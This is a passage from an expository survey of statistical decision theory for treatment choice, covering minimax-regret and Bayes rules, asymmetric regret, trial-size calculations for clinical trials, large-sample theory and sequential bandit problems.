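The least favourable prior puts 64% of its weight on μ = 0.625 and 36% on μ = 0. Rejecting after a failure adds 0.64 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.09 to prior expected regret, and adopting adds 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09. The planner is therefore indifferent, and any probability of adopting after a failure gives a Bayes rule, but only a probability of 0.36 makes regret equal in the two states.

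In *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, Manski (2003) characterised the reasonable rules for a trial of an innovation against a known standard and showed that the minimax-regret rule is practical to compute. This paper is the working-paper version of his 2004 article.

### Two treatments compared in a trial

When both treatments are uncertain, Manski at first bounded the worst-case regret of the empirical success rule instead of calculating it. The 1999 version of his paper, *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, used a theorem of Wassily Hoeffding's that bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, each treatment has n patients, and the true difference in average outcomes is d. By Hoeffding's theorem, the worse treatment has the better sample average with probability at most e^(−nd²).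 Regret is then at most d × e^(−nd²), which is at most 0.43/√n for any d.

The bound holds for every possible distribution of outcomes, but it is loose. A planner relying on it would need about 1,840 patients in each group to guarantee a worst-case regret of 0.01. Manski and Tetenov computed the regret directly for 145 patients per group, which is enough to meet the same target.

*Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) applied such bounds to the use of covariates, which are characteristics, such as age, that might affect how well a treatment works. A planner who chooses a treatment separately for each age group can tailor the choice, but has data on fewer patients for each one. Manski derived a sample size above which using more covariates is certain to give lower worst-case regret. His numerical results suggested that researchers were too reluctant to use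 covariates.

In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) replaced the bounds with exact solutions. In one of his designs, a fair coin assigns each of N participants to one of two treatments, and each outcome is a success or a failure. Under the minimax-regret rule, a success on treatment 1 or a failure on treatment 0 counts as a vote for treatment 1, and a failure on treatment 1 or a success on treatment 0 counts as a vote for treatment 0. The planner chooses the treatment with more votes and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

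To see why this rule is minimax-regret, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two success rates. Each participant votes for treatment 1 with probability

½μ₁ + ½(1 − μ₀) = ½(1 + μ₁ − μ₀)

The chance that the majority is wrong and the regret therefore depend only on the difference between the rates. Nature picks the difference d with the highest regret. It also makes the two rates add up to 1, with even odds on which treatment is better, so that the vote count is the only useful feature of the data. A success on one treatment is then exactly as informative as a failure on the other, so the Bayes rule is to follow the majority.

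| Participants | Difference Nature picks | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.087 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.0495 |
| 1,100 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

A single participant reduces worst-case regret by three-quarters. Bringing it below 0.05 takes at least eleven participants, which explains the title of Karl Schlag's 2006 working paper on the problem, "Eleven tests needed for a recommendation".

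If the two groups turn out to be the same size, the majority favours the treatment with more successes, so voting and the empirical success rule agree. They can disagree if the groups differ in size. Suppose 7 of 10 patients recover on treatment 0 and all 3 recover on treatment 1. Treatment 1 has the better average, but treatment 0 wins the vote by 7 to 6. Stoye gives an example with 1,100 participants in which the minimax-regret choice looks plainly wrong once the results are in. If the design fixes two equal groups, the empirical success rule is exactly minimax-regret.

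The results for yes-or-no outcomes extend to any outcome between 0 and 1, such as a test score, through a method called coarsening. The planner replaces each outcome y with a random draw that is a success with probability y and a failure otherwise, then applies the rule for yes-or-no outcomes. The draws have the same averages as the original outcomes, so regret is the same as in the yes-or-no problem with those averages. Worst-case regret is therefore no higher than in the yes-or-no problem, and no rule can make it lower than the minimum there, because the larger problem includes every yes-or-no case.

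The resulting rule minimizes worst-case regret but wastes information. Suppose ten people receive each treatment, and everyone scores 0.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Anyone who saw these scores would choose the first treatment, but after coarsening them the planner chooses the second about a third of the time.

The exact theory gives a more extreme answer on covariates than Manski's bounds did. Stoye shows that the minimax-regret rule treats each group as a separate problem unless the planner can say in advance how the effects in different groups are related. Suppose there are two equally large towns, and the treatment could be a complete success in one and a complete failure in the other. Any rule that gives both towns the same treatment has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5, no better than ignoring the data, while separate rules with one participant per town keep it to 0.125.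 But if the planner divides people by so many characteristics that most groups have no participants, the minimax-regret rule amounts to tossing a coin for most people. Few planners would accept that, because most think the effect in one group is some guide to the effect in another.

### Weighting harm more heavily than missed benefit

These results treat the two mistakes symmetrically. Many people think this is wrong for medicine, where regulators worry more about approving a harmful drug than about rejecting a useful one. Tetenov (2012) gave the mistakes different weights in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*. He called the regret from adopting an inferior innovation Type I regret and the regret from rejecting a superior one Type II regret, after the two kinds of error in significance testing. He derived exact rules for normal, yes-or-no and bounded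 outcomes.

In the normal example, let the planner count Type I regret K times as heavily as Type II regret. The best rule is to adopt if X exceeds a cut-off t that makes the two worst cases equal:

K × max over h > 0 of [h × Φ(−t − h)] = max over θ > 0 of [θ × Φ(t − θ)]

Here h is the size of the harm if the innovation is worse. Each cut-off corresponds to a one-sided significance level, the chance of adopting an innovation whose true effect is zero.

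| Weight on Type I regret (K) | Cut-off, in standard errors | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% |

A planner who uses a conventional 5% test thus acts as though harm from a new treatment were 102 times as bad as missing an equal benefit. Psychologists who study loss aversion in gambles usually find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, which would correspond to a 40% test.

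The weight is so large because regret depends on the size of mistakes. If all mistakes counted equally, a weight of 19 would justify a 5% test, since 19 × 5% equals 95%. But under a 5% test, the planner adopts harmful treatments mostly when the harm is small. Type I regret peaks at a harm of 0.41 standard errors, where the planner adopts the treatment only 2% of the time. Type II regret peaks at a benefit of 1.45 standard errors, where the planner rejects the treatment 58% of the time.

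The pessimistic planner's cut-off of 2 would need a weight of about 320. An observer who saw only the cut-off could not tell whether the planner doubted that the policy worked or cared much more about harm than benefit.

### More than two treatments, and groups of unequal size

With several treatments and equal groups, there is a proof that the empirical success rule is minimax-regret that does not require anyone to guess Nature's prior. Masten (2023), in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, reproduces it from papers that Raghu Raj Bahadur, Leo Goodman and Erich Lehmann published between 1950 and 1966. It has three steps:

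1. If the groups are equal and the noise is alike, swapping the labels of the treatments leaves the problem unchanged.
2. Take any rule and average it over all the ways of swapping the labels. The averaged rule treats every label alike, and its worst-case regret is no higher than that of the original rule. The planner therefore needs to consider only rules that treat the labels alike.
3. Among these rules, the empirical success rule has the lowest regret in every state, so it also has the lowest worst-case regret.

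The third step also applies to prior expected regret, because a rule with the lowest regret in every state has the lowest average regret, whatever the weights. A planner whose prior does not favour any treatment can limit the search to the same rules, and will also choose the empirical success rule. So in a trial with equal groups, planners using the two criteria disagree only if the Bayesian planner's prior favours one treatment over another.

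*A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* extends the Schlag and Stoye rule to any number of treatments with groups of equal size, and shows that the game argument and coarsening still work. With J treatments, Nature needs to put weight on at most J states, as *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) proves for the large-sample version of the problem. This makes the least favourable prior much easier to find.

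The symmetry argument fails if the groups differ in size, because swapping the labels then changes which treatment has the more precise average. Masten compared several rules in such trials and found that the empirical success rule performs poorly. Suppose 300 patients receive a treatment that cures 60% of patients, and 3 receive one that cures 50%. The smaller group's average will be 67% or 100% half of the time, so a planner who picks the treatment with the higher average chooses the worse one in about half of all trials.

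Schlag suggested discarding results at random until the groups are equal. In this example, the planner would discard 297 of the 300 results and choose the worse treatment 41% of the time instead of 50%. But if the treatment in the small group cures 70% of patients instead, discarding data raises the error rate from 22% to 40%. Neither rule is better in every state, and Masten notes that nobody knows the exact minimax-regret rule when the design fixes groups of unequal size. Of the five rules he compared for groups of three and two patients, the empirical success rule was the best. He advises keeping the groups equal if there is no prior reason to distinguish the treatments.

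### Problems in which many rules tie

An exact solution does not always lead to a recommendation. In the quantile problem from *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, the planner chooses between two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1. If the trial gives data on both treatments, every rule, including those that ignore the data, has a worst-case regret of 1, the highest possible value.

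The cause is that a quantile can jump when the chance of recovery changes slightly. Suppose the old treatment cures 50.5% of patients and the new one 48%, so the median patient recovers only under the old treatment. A planner who cares about the median runs a trial with 100 patients in each group and follows the empirical success rule. The planner chooses the new treatment in about 36% of trials, which makes the overall chance of recovery 49.6%. The median patient then does not recover, and regret is 1, although the chance of recovery is less than a percentage point below the best possible. The paper proves that for any rule, however large the sample, some state of the world produces a similar result.

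If the planner already knows the relevant quantile for the old treatment, the recommendation depends only on that number. The planner should never adopt the new treatment if the known quantile is above 0.5 and should always adopt it if the quantile is below 0.5, whatever the trial shows. At exactly 0.5, all rules tie again. The paper's simulation computes the regret of four rules over a grid of 18,564 possible distributions of the new treatment's outcomes. These are the results when the planner cares about the 10th percentile, the known value is 0.5, and the trial has 30 participants:

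| Rule | Largest regret | Mean regret if old outcomes take only two values | Mean regret if old outcomes are spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Always adopt | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Adopt on a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Never adopt | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The mean regrets, which range from 0 to 0.43, are prior expected regrets under a prior that gives all 18,564 distributions the same weight. "Never adopt" does well because very few of these distributions have a 10th percentile above 0.5. The paper suggests falling back on a rule that is minimax-regret for the average outcome.

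Ties also occur when even an unlimited sample would not show which choice is better. Suppose the planner has a trial from one region and must decide for another, where the effect may differ by up to C standard errors of the estimate. The worst-case regret of "adopt if X is positive" is the maximum of (ε + C) × Φ(−ε) over ε, the effect in the trial region. Lim and Park take this expression from the work of Kohei Yata. The maximum is 0.17 when C = 0 and 0.51 when C = 1, so allowing for a difference of one standard error between the regions triples worst-case regret, though the best rule stays the same.

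Once C exceeds about 1.25, Nature's best strategy is to set the effect in the trial region to zero and the effect in the other region to C or −C with equal probability. The data are then useless, and every rule has an expected regret of C/2. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that infinitely many rules are minimax-regret if the gap is wide enough, and that all of them sometimes randomise. To choose among these rules, they identify the one that randomises least often and propose a more refined regret criterion that can distinguish between them.

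### Penalising large regrets

All the results so far average regret over samples before looking for the worst state. A planner who follows the empirical success rule may therefore switch from treating nobody to treating everybody because of one patient. If a success counts as +1, a failure as −1, and the status quo is worth zero, the rule treats everyone after 100 successes and 99 failures. If one of those successes had been a failure, it would treat no one.

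Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, square the regret in each sample before averaging, which penalises rules that occasionally go badly wrong. Let p be the planner's probability that the treatment is beneficial, and let the planner treat a fraction a of the population. With a two-point prior, the expected regret is proportional to

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a

This is a straight line in a, so the planner should treat everyone if p exceeds one half and no one if it is below. With squared regret, the expression becomes

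p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²

which is lowest at a = p. The planner should treat a fraction of people equal to the probability that the treatment works. In the normal case, the least favourable prior has weight on θ = ±1.23 standard errors. The minimax rule is to treat a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−2.46t)) of the population, where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. With 100 successes and 99 failures the planner treats 54% of people, and 46% if one outcome switches. At t = 1.64, the cut-off for a 5% test, the planner treats 98%.

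The minimax rule for squared regret makes regret more stable across samples, but it can raise average regret. In one simulation, the true effect is 1 and the planner has a single observation with a standard error of 1. Under the empirical success rule, the planner treats nobody in 16% of samples and so has the largest possible regret, 1. Under the minimax rule for squared regret, regret exceeds 0.95 in only 1.4% of samples, but average regret is 0.21 instead of 0.16. A planner who cares only about average welfare has no reason to accept this increase.

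Squaring regret also changes which rule is best for a planner with a prior, because the oracle's average payoff no longer cancels when the planner compares rules. The best rule is then usually fractional as well, and it no longer has the highest expected payoff.

### Computing the equilibrium

When nobody can guess Nature's prior, a computer can search for it using fictitious play, a method for solving games. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the method converges for finite two-person zero-sum games. In each of many rounds, the planner chooses the Bayes rule for a prior made up of all the states Nature has picked so far, and Nature then picks the state in which the average of all the planner's rules so far has the highest regret. Economists adapted the method to treatment choice in 2025.

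The one-patient trial can be worked out by hand. The planner adopts after a success in every round, so only the planner's response to a failure changes.

| Round | Planner's response to a failure | Average chance of adopting after a failure | State Nature picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | 0 | μ = 0.625 |
| 2 | Adopt | 0.50 | μ = 0 |
| 3 | Reject | 0.33 | μ = 0.625 |

After three rounds, the average rule adopts with probability 0.33 after a failure, and its worst-case regret is 0.094. Nature's picks so far amount to a prior with two-thirds of its weight on 0.625, for which the Bayes rule has an expected regret of 0.083. By the inequality at the start of this section, the minimax-regret value lies between 0.083 and 0.094. The true value is 0.09, reached by adopting with probability 0.36 after a failure. A user can stop once the two bounds are close enough, since the gap between them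 limits how far the current rule's worst-case regret can be above the minimum.

The computing time grows quickly with the number of treatments, the sample size and the variety of states Nature can choose from. Each round also requires finding the worst state for a complicated rule. If the search misses that state, the upper bound is too low and the rule looks better than it is.

### Relying on a worst case

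The exact minimum of worst-case regret is useful even to a planner who does not intend to use the minimax-regret rule. In the normal example, no rule has a worst-case regret below 0.17 standard errors, so a simpler rule with a worst case of 0.18 is not worth improving by that criterion. A planner can also work out before a trial how many participants would keep worst-case regret below a given amount.

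The guarantee depends on the set of states, and the proofs usually allow almost any state. In the quantile problem with a known value of 0.5, the exact worst-case regret of the empirical success rule is 0.5. In the simulation for the 90th percentile with spread-out old outcomes, its largest regret on the grid was 0.02, while the three rules that ignore the data still had 0.5. The grid leaves out the distributions that the proof uses to establish the empirical success rule's worst-case regret. A planner would choose the empirical success rule if they considered those distributions far-fetched, but would have no reason to prefer it if they included them.

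The least favourable priors in Stoye's voting problem are similarly narrow. Lim and Park prove that every one of them puts all its weight on a single size of effect. With 1,100 participants, that size is a 2.3-percentage-point difference in success rates. The minimax-regret rule is therefore the best response to a prior that gives zero probability to a difference of 10 or 40 points, even though a planner using the rule has not ruled out either.

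## Large-sample results: how fast each kind of regret falls

The exact results hold for one sample size at a time. To see how each kind of regret responds to more data, suppose that each of n households supplies one measurement of the policy's effect. The measurements have mean θ and standard deviation σ, so their average has a standard error of σ/√n. The regret of "adopt if the sample mean is positive" is then

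R(θ) = |θ| × Φ(−|θ|√n/σ)

For any fixed θ other than zero, regret shrinks very quickly as n grows. With σ = 1 and θ = 0.5, regret after 100 observations is about one seven-millionth. Neither criterion holds θ fixed, though. The worst state changes as n grows, and most priors put some weight on states very close to zero, where even a large sample can lead to the wrong choice.

### Two rates from one curve

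The regret curve always has the same shape. It peaks at |θ| = 0.75 standard errors, where regret is 0.17 standard errors, so worst-case regret is about 0.17σ/√n. Quadrupling the sample size halves both the height of the peak and the value of |θ| where it occurs.

Prior expected regret is the area under the curve after weighting by the prior density, π(θ). More data makes the hump narrower as well as lower. Both its height and its width shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the area shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To get the exact constant, measure θ in standard errors by writing θ = uσ/√n:

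r = ∫ |θ| Φ(−|θ|√n/σ) π(θ) dθ = (σ²/n) ∫ |u| Φ(−|u|) π(uσ/√n) du

As n grows, π(uσ/√n) approaches π(0), the prior density at zero, provided the density is smooth there. The remaining integral, of |u|Φ(−|u|), is one half. So

r ≈ π(0)σ²/(2n)

Only the density at zero matters, because with a large sample the planner makes mistakes only when the policy's effect is close to nothing.

### How many observations a planner needs

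With σ = 1 and a regret target of 0.01, the worst-case formula gives n = (0.17/0.01)² = 289. A standard normal prior has a density of 0.399 at zero, so the prior formula gives n = 0.399/(2 × 0.01), or about 20. The exact expected regret under this prior is 0.399 × (1 − √(n/(n + 1))), which is 0.0101 at 19 observations and 0.0096 at 20.

| Target regret | Observations, worst-case regret | Observations, standard normal prior |
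|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 289 | 20 |
| 0.001 | about 28,900 | 199 |

The gap between the required sample sizes widens as the regret target gets stricter, because cutting the target to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data under worst-case regret and ten times as much under prior expected regret.

The planner who stops at 20 observations accepts a worst-case regret of 0.038, at θ = ±0.17. The planner's own prior also puts a probability of about one third on states where regret exceeds 0.01. Average regret meets the target because regret is lower, and usually negligible, in the remaining states.

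The figure of 20 depends on the prior. If the planner expects small effects and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at zero is ten times as high and the formula gives 200 observations. The exact answer is 129, because this prior is not approximately flat over the range where mistakes happen. Priors concentrated more tightly around zero eventually need less data, because mistakes then do little harm. Among normal priors centred on zero, the one that requires the most data has a standard deviation of about 0.066 and needs 144 observations, half the worst-case figure.

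### Trial sizes in medicine

In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) proposed choosing the size of a clinical trial by worst-case regret. They call a rule ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε in every state. They published the proposal in 2016 as *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*.

Their figure of 145 patients per group for ε = 0.01 follows almost exactly from the formula above. With a yes-or-no outcome and success rates near one half, each patient's outcome has a variance of 1/4, so the difference between the observed success rates of two groups of n patients has a variance of 0.5/n. That halves the 289 to 144.5.

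Conventional trials are much larger. Researchers usually choose enough patients for a 5% significance test to have an 80% or 90% chance (the test's power) of detecting some clinically important difference. The table compares the two approaches. The first row is the same calculation for a planner whose prior for the difference in success rates is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The other rows come from Manski and Tetenov's computations.

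| Basis for the trial size | Rule for choosing | Patients per group | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expected regret of 0.01 | Empirical success | 65 | 0.015 |
| Worst-case regret of 0.01 | Empirical success | 145 | 0.010 |
| 80% power to detect 10 points | 5% test | 309 | 0.034 |
| 80% power to detect 5 points | 5% test | 1,236 | 0.017 |
| Worst-case regret of 0.01 | 5% test | 3,488 | 0.010 |

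The trial with 309 patients per group has more than twice as many patients as the one with 145, but its worst-case regret is over three times as high. At the 10-point difference it was designed to detect, the test misses the improvement 20% of the time, so regret is only 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Regret is highest, at about 0.034, when the new treatment is better by about 6 points, because the test then misses the improvement 58% of the time. If the researchers instead chose the treatment with the better average, the same trial would have a worst-case regret of about 0.007, and about 13 patients per group would be enough to match the test's 0.034.

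Manski and Tetenov also bound the regret for trials with several treatments. A hypertension trial of six drugs and a placebo enrolled between 178 and 188 patients per group, taking 15 percentage points as the smallest important difference. By Manski and Tetenov's bound, 81 per group would have kept worst-case regret below 0.15. That target may be too lenient, since it allows an average loss as big as a difference doctors consider important.

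*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) reworks a real trial in more detail. The trial, MSLT-II, compared surgical removal of lymph nodes with monitoring for patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. Its investigators enrolled 1,939 patients, having calculated that 1,925 would give them an 83% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in three-year survival. They therefore accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point loss, a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Surgery can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, which Manski and Tetenov counted as a loss of one fifth of the value of survival. With that adjustment, 244 patients per group, or 488 in total, would keep regret below 0.0085 in every state.

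The investigators had agreed to 0.0085 as a limit only for a 5-point difference, not for every state, so they would probably have tolerated a higher worst-case regret. However, 488 patients are enough only if doctors will choose whichever treatment has the better average outcome, even when the difference is far from statistically significant. Manski and Tetenov limit their argument to trials of treatments already in use. They acknowledge that the size of a trial meant to win approval for a drug may also have to reflect the law and the incentives of the firm paying for it.

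### States that move with the sample size

The normal formula is enough for a simple average, but planners often rely on complicated statistical models whose exact regret nobody can calculate. Ordinary large-sample theory does little to distinguish between rules for these models, because at any fixed non-zero θ every reasonable rule eventually makes the right choice as the sample grows.

Local asymptotics avoids this by studying states that get closer to zero as the sample grows. In the example, it has four steps.

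1. Write the state as θ = h/√n, where h stays fixed. The effect and the standard error then shrink together, so the choice is equally hard at every sample size.
2. Multiply regret by √n to stop it from vanishing. For "adopt if the sample mean is positive", scaled regret is |h|Φ(−|h|/σ), whatever n is.
3. Replace the whole dataset by a single draw Z from a normal distribution with mean h and variance σ². This is the limit problem.
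4. Find the best rule in the limit problem, and then a rule for real data that behaves in the same way when n is large.

The third step relies on a theorem by Lucien Le Cam. In smooth models, any sequence of rules whose behaviour converges as n grows has the same limiting behaviour as some rule in the limit problem. No such sequence can therefore do better in the limit than the best rule in the limit problem. As *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) explains, the analysis keeps only the possibilities that are hard to distinguish from the truth in order to imitate the situation of someone with a finite sample.

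Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*, applied this method to treatment choice. In their 2005 working paper, they allow the model to have many unknown parameters, so Z is a draw from a multivariate normal distribution, and the treatment effect is a weighted sum of the components of its mean. They prove that the minimax-regret rule in the limit problem is to adopt if the same weighted sum of the components of Z is positive, and that this rule's worst-case regret is 0.17 times the standard deviation of that sum. With real data, the corresponding rule is to adopt if an efficient estimate of the effect (one with the smallest possible large-sample variance) is positive. This is a plug-in rule, because the planner acts as if the estimate were the truth.

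A noisier estimate raises the whole regret curve. If the measurements are normally distributed, the sample median has a variance about 57% higher than the sample mean. A planner who adopts when the median is positive therefore has a worst-case regret of 0.21σ/√n, compared with 0.17σ/√n for the mean, and needs 454 observations instead of 289 to reduce it to 0.01σ.

Hirano and Porter show that the result also holds when researchers assume almost nothing about the distribution of outcomes. With a fixed number of groups, picking the treatment with the better average outcome in each group is then asymptotically minimax-regret. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) applies their theorem to a welfare measure that is sensitive to inequality. The best rule is again to treat if the estimated gain in that measure is positive.

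### When the prior stops mattering

Hirano and Porter found that the Bayesian and minimax solutions are the same in the limit problem. This is because a smooth prior is almost flat over a range of a few standard errors. A planner with a flat prior expects h to equal Z, and therefore adopts if Z is positive.

The pessimistic planner from earlier sections shows how this happens. The planner's prior has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and σ is 1, so one observation here gives as much information as the whole trial did in the earlier example. The planner adopts if the sample mean exceeds 2/n.

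| Observations | Bayes cut-off | Expected regret, Bayes rule | Expected regret, adopt if positive | Share avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 44% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.0083 | 0.0096 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 | 4% |

The avoidable part of expected regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², while the total falls only in proportion to 1/n. By 100 observations, the planner loses almost nothing by ignoring the prior when choosing the rule. The prior still affects how much regret to expect, and therefore how much data is worth collecting, because π(0) remains in the formula at every n.

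In several situations, the prior continues to affect the choice itself. For example, if the planner's prior gives no weight to positive effects, no sample will lead to adoption.

Regret also may not fall to zero when the data cannot show which option is better. Suppose a trial compares two treatments but cannot recruit from a group that makes up 2% of the patients who will eventually be treated. The treatments might be equally good for everyone else, while in the missing group one always succeeds and the other always fails. The trial would provide no evidence about which one succeeds. Any rule then has regret of at least 0.01 in one of the two cases, even with a million participants. Manski and Tetenov's bounds for such trials also stop falling at a level that depends on the share of patients left out.

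The agreement also depends on averaging regret itself, rather than its square, over samples. Kitagawa and colleagues apply the same limit method to squared regret and find that the best rules still treat only a fraction of people. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, the minimax rule is to treat 92% of people, while a planner with a flat prior who minimizes expected squared regret would treat 96%. More data does not close this gap.

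### When there are finitely many states

Prior expected regret falls much faster than 1/n if the planner is certain that θ is one of a few separate values. Suppose θ is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and σ = 1. Regret is then 0.5 × Φ(−0.5√n). Reducing it to 0.01 takes 17 observations, 0.001 takes 34 and 0.0001 takes 51. Each tenfold reduction takes about 17 more observations, whereas with a smooth prior it takes a sample ten times as large.

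Park and Lee, who proved that the Bayes rule's regret falls exponentially in such problems, also found the exact rate. A group of states is incompatible if no single action is best in all of them. The rate depends on the incompatible group whose states are hardest to tell apart, as measured by Chernoff information. The prior and the sizes of the losses do not affect the rate, but it does depend on which actions have positive regret in which states.

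For example, suppose a patient has one of three conditions, and a blood test gives readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, 1 or 2, depending on the condition. If each of three drugs works for only one condition, a different one for each drug, the doctor has to identify the condition. Neighbouring conditions are hard to distinguish, so regret falls roughly like e^(−n/8) after n readings. If instead each drug is harmful in a different condition and equally good in the other two, the doctor only has to avoid the harmful drug. Any two conditions share a safe drug, though no drug is safe in all three. Regret then falls roughly like e^(−n/2), so the doctor needs about a quarter as many readings for the same regret.

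These exponential rates are consistent with the slower worst-case rate because the least favourable prior changes with the sample size. In the adopt-or-reject problem that prior also has only two states, but they are at ±0.75σ/√n, so they move closer together as n grows. A planner who rules out a range around zero in advance gets the exponential rate because the worst case can no longer fall in that range. Planners can rarely be that certain about a real policy. Even when the two states are fixed, the fast rate helps only once the sample is large enough to tell them apart. With θ = ±0.1, it takes 165 observations to bring regret down to 0.01.

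### Many weak effects at once

The calculations so far assume that additional data bear on the same decision. But online companies often use a larger sample to divide users more finely, which creates new decisions. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (Koch, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, with K groups of about n users each. The company chooses whether to treat each group. The effect in each group is h/√n for some bounded h, which is comparable to the standard error of its estimate. As the company collects more data, K grows and n stays the same.

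Worst-case regret, averaged over the groups and multiplied by √n, provably does not shrink as K grows. If effects of at least 0.75 standard errors are possible, it stays at 0.17σ, the value for a single decision. The best rule under the least favourable prior has the same expected regret. The rule that achieves this value treats each group according to its own estimate and ignores the others.

This is consistent with Robbins's example, in which the planner learned from a thousand estimates that good products were rare and so made fewer mistakes, because Koch and colleagues take the worst case over every pattern of effects. Those patterns include an even split between +0.75σ and −0.75σ, for which the best cut-off is zero, so learning the pattern does not help.

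A company cannot learn the ideal policy, but it can learn, extremely slowly, how much that policy would earn. The mean squared error of the best estimate falls in proportion to (log log K / log K)², where K is the number of groups. Going from a million groups to a trillion reduces the error by a factor of only about 2.5.

Regret does go to zero if similar users respond similarly, because the company can then average over neighbouring groups. Averaging introduces some bias but reduces noise, and Koch and colleagues bound the regret by the size of the bias plus 0.17 times the remaining standard error. If the effect changes no faster than a fixed rate as user characteristics change, regret falls in proportion to K^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of characteristics. Halving regret then takes 8 times as many groups when d = 1 and 128 times as many when d = 5. Koch and colleagues applied this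 kind of smoothing to two large experiments at Netflix and found that personalised policies could do better than giving everyone the same treatment.

The 1/n rate for prior expected regret also fails in this setting, because it requires a prior much wider than the standard error. If most of a company's effects are as small as its measurement error, its prior is not that wide.

### Ranking procedures for every sample size

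A finite-sample criterion compares rules for the sample in hand, while an asymptotic criterion compares sequences of rules, one for each possible sample size, even though the researcher will use only one of those rules. In *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk*, the economist Ricky Li (2026) examines how the usual asymptotic criterion combines performance across sample sizes. He finds that the literature defines this criterion in two ways, both of which take the worst case over h. One definition then uses the best performance that recurs at ever larger sample sizes, and the other uses the worst performance that recurs.

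In his example, a researcher estimating an average reports the sample mean if the sample size n is a power of ten, and otherwise adds C/√n to it. The scaled squared error is 1 at powers of ten and 1 + C² at all other sample sizes. Under the more lenient definition, the procedure is as good as the sample mean, because its error returns to 1 at every power of ten, however large the sample gets. Under the stricter one, its error is 1 + C², which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing C.

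Li chooses between the strict and lenient definitions by asking what a reasonable researcher would prefer before knowing the sample size. Suppose one procedure has a scaled error of 1 when n is even and 10 when it is odd, and another has the reverse. Tossing a coin to decide which to use gives an expected scaled error of 5.5 at every sample size. This is better than the 10 each procedure scores under the strict definition, but worse than the 1 each scores under the lenient one. Li argues that a researcher should welcome this kind of hedge, an axiom he calls Sample Uncertainty Aversion. He proves that this axiom, together with his others, implies the strict definition.

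The choice of definition makes no difference for the plug-in rule, because its scaled regret converges to a single curve. Li proves that the two definitions agree for every procedure with this property. His argument matters mainly for claims that a rule is optimal among all possible sequences of rules, including those whose scaled regret does not converge.

### Applying a limit to one sample

The normal approximation can be accurate in very small samples. For a trial with one patient per group and yes-or-no outcomes, the formula gives a worst-case regret of 0.12, and the exact value is 0.125. But a limit theorem does not guarantee such accuracy, because it does not specify how large n must be.

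Rare, large benefits are one reason the normal formula can be inaccurate. Suppose a programme costs each household $1 and gives one household in 500 a gain of $1,001. The average net gain is about $1, so the planner should adopt the programme. A trial with 100 households has an 82% chance of including no winner, and the planner will then reject the programme. The normal formula puts the chance of rejection at 41%, so regret is about twice what the formula gives.

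Limit results can also fail to distinguish rules that differ greatly in practice. The pessimistic planner's rule and "adopt if the sample mean is positive" are equivalent in the limit, but with four observations the second has nearly twice the prior expected regret of the first. Many theorems establish only a rate, which allows even larger differences between rules. As Opocher explains, economists who cannot find the exact minimax rule often settle for showing that a rule's worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Rules with worst-case regrets of 0.17σ/√n and 1.7σ/√n both meet that standard, although a planner using the second would need 100 times as much data to get the same guarantee.

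## Theory of sequential experiments

In the problems so far, the planner collects a sample and then makes one decision. Often the decisions come one at a time, and each supplies data for the next. For instance, households might enrol in the cash-transfer programme one after another, with the planner deciding about each after seeing how earlier recipients fared. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, which are nicknamed bandits because they take players' money. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a worthier application than gambling.

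Using the option that looks best earns the most now, but trying another might reveal something better. Herbert Robbins posed this problem in 1952 and gave a simple solution, which Lai and Siegmund describe in *Herbert Robbins* (2018). With two options, the planner uses the one with the better average so far, except at increasingly rare times fixed in advance, when the planner tries the one with less data. In the long run, the average payoff approaches that of the better option.

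### Adding up regret over many choices

Let T be the number of choices, also called the horizon. Each use of an inferior option a loses, on average, the gap Δ_a between its mean payoff and that of the best option. If N_a is the number of times the planner uses it, the regret in state θ is

R_T(θ) = Σ Δ_a × E[N_a]

As before, worst-case regret is the largest value of R_T(θ) and Bayes regret is its prior average.

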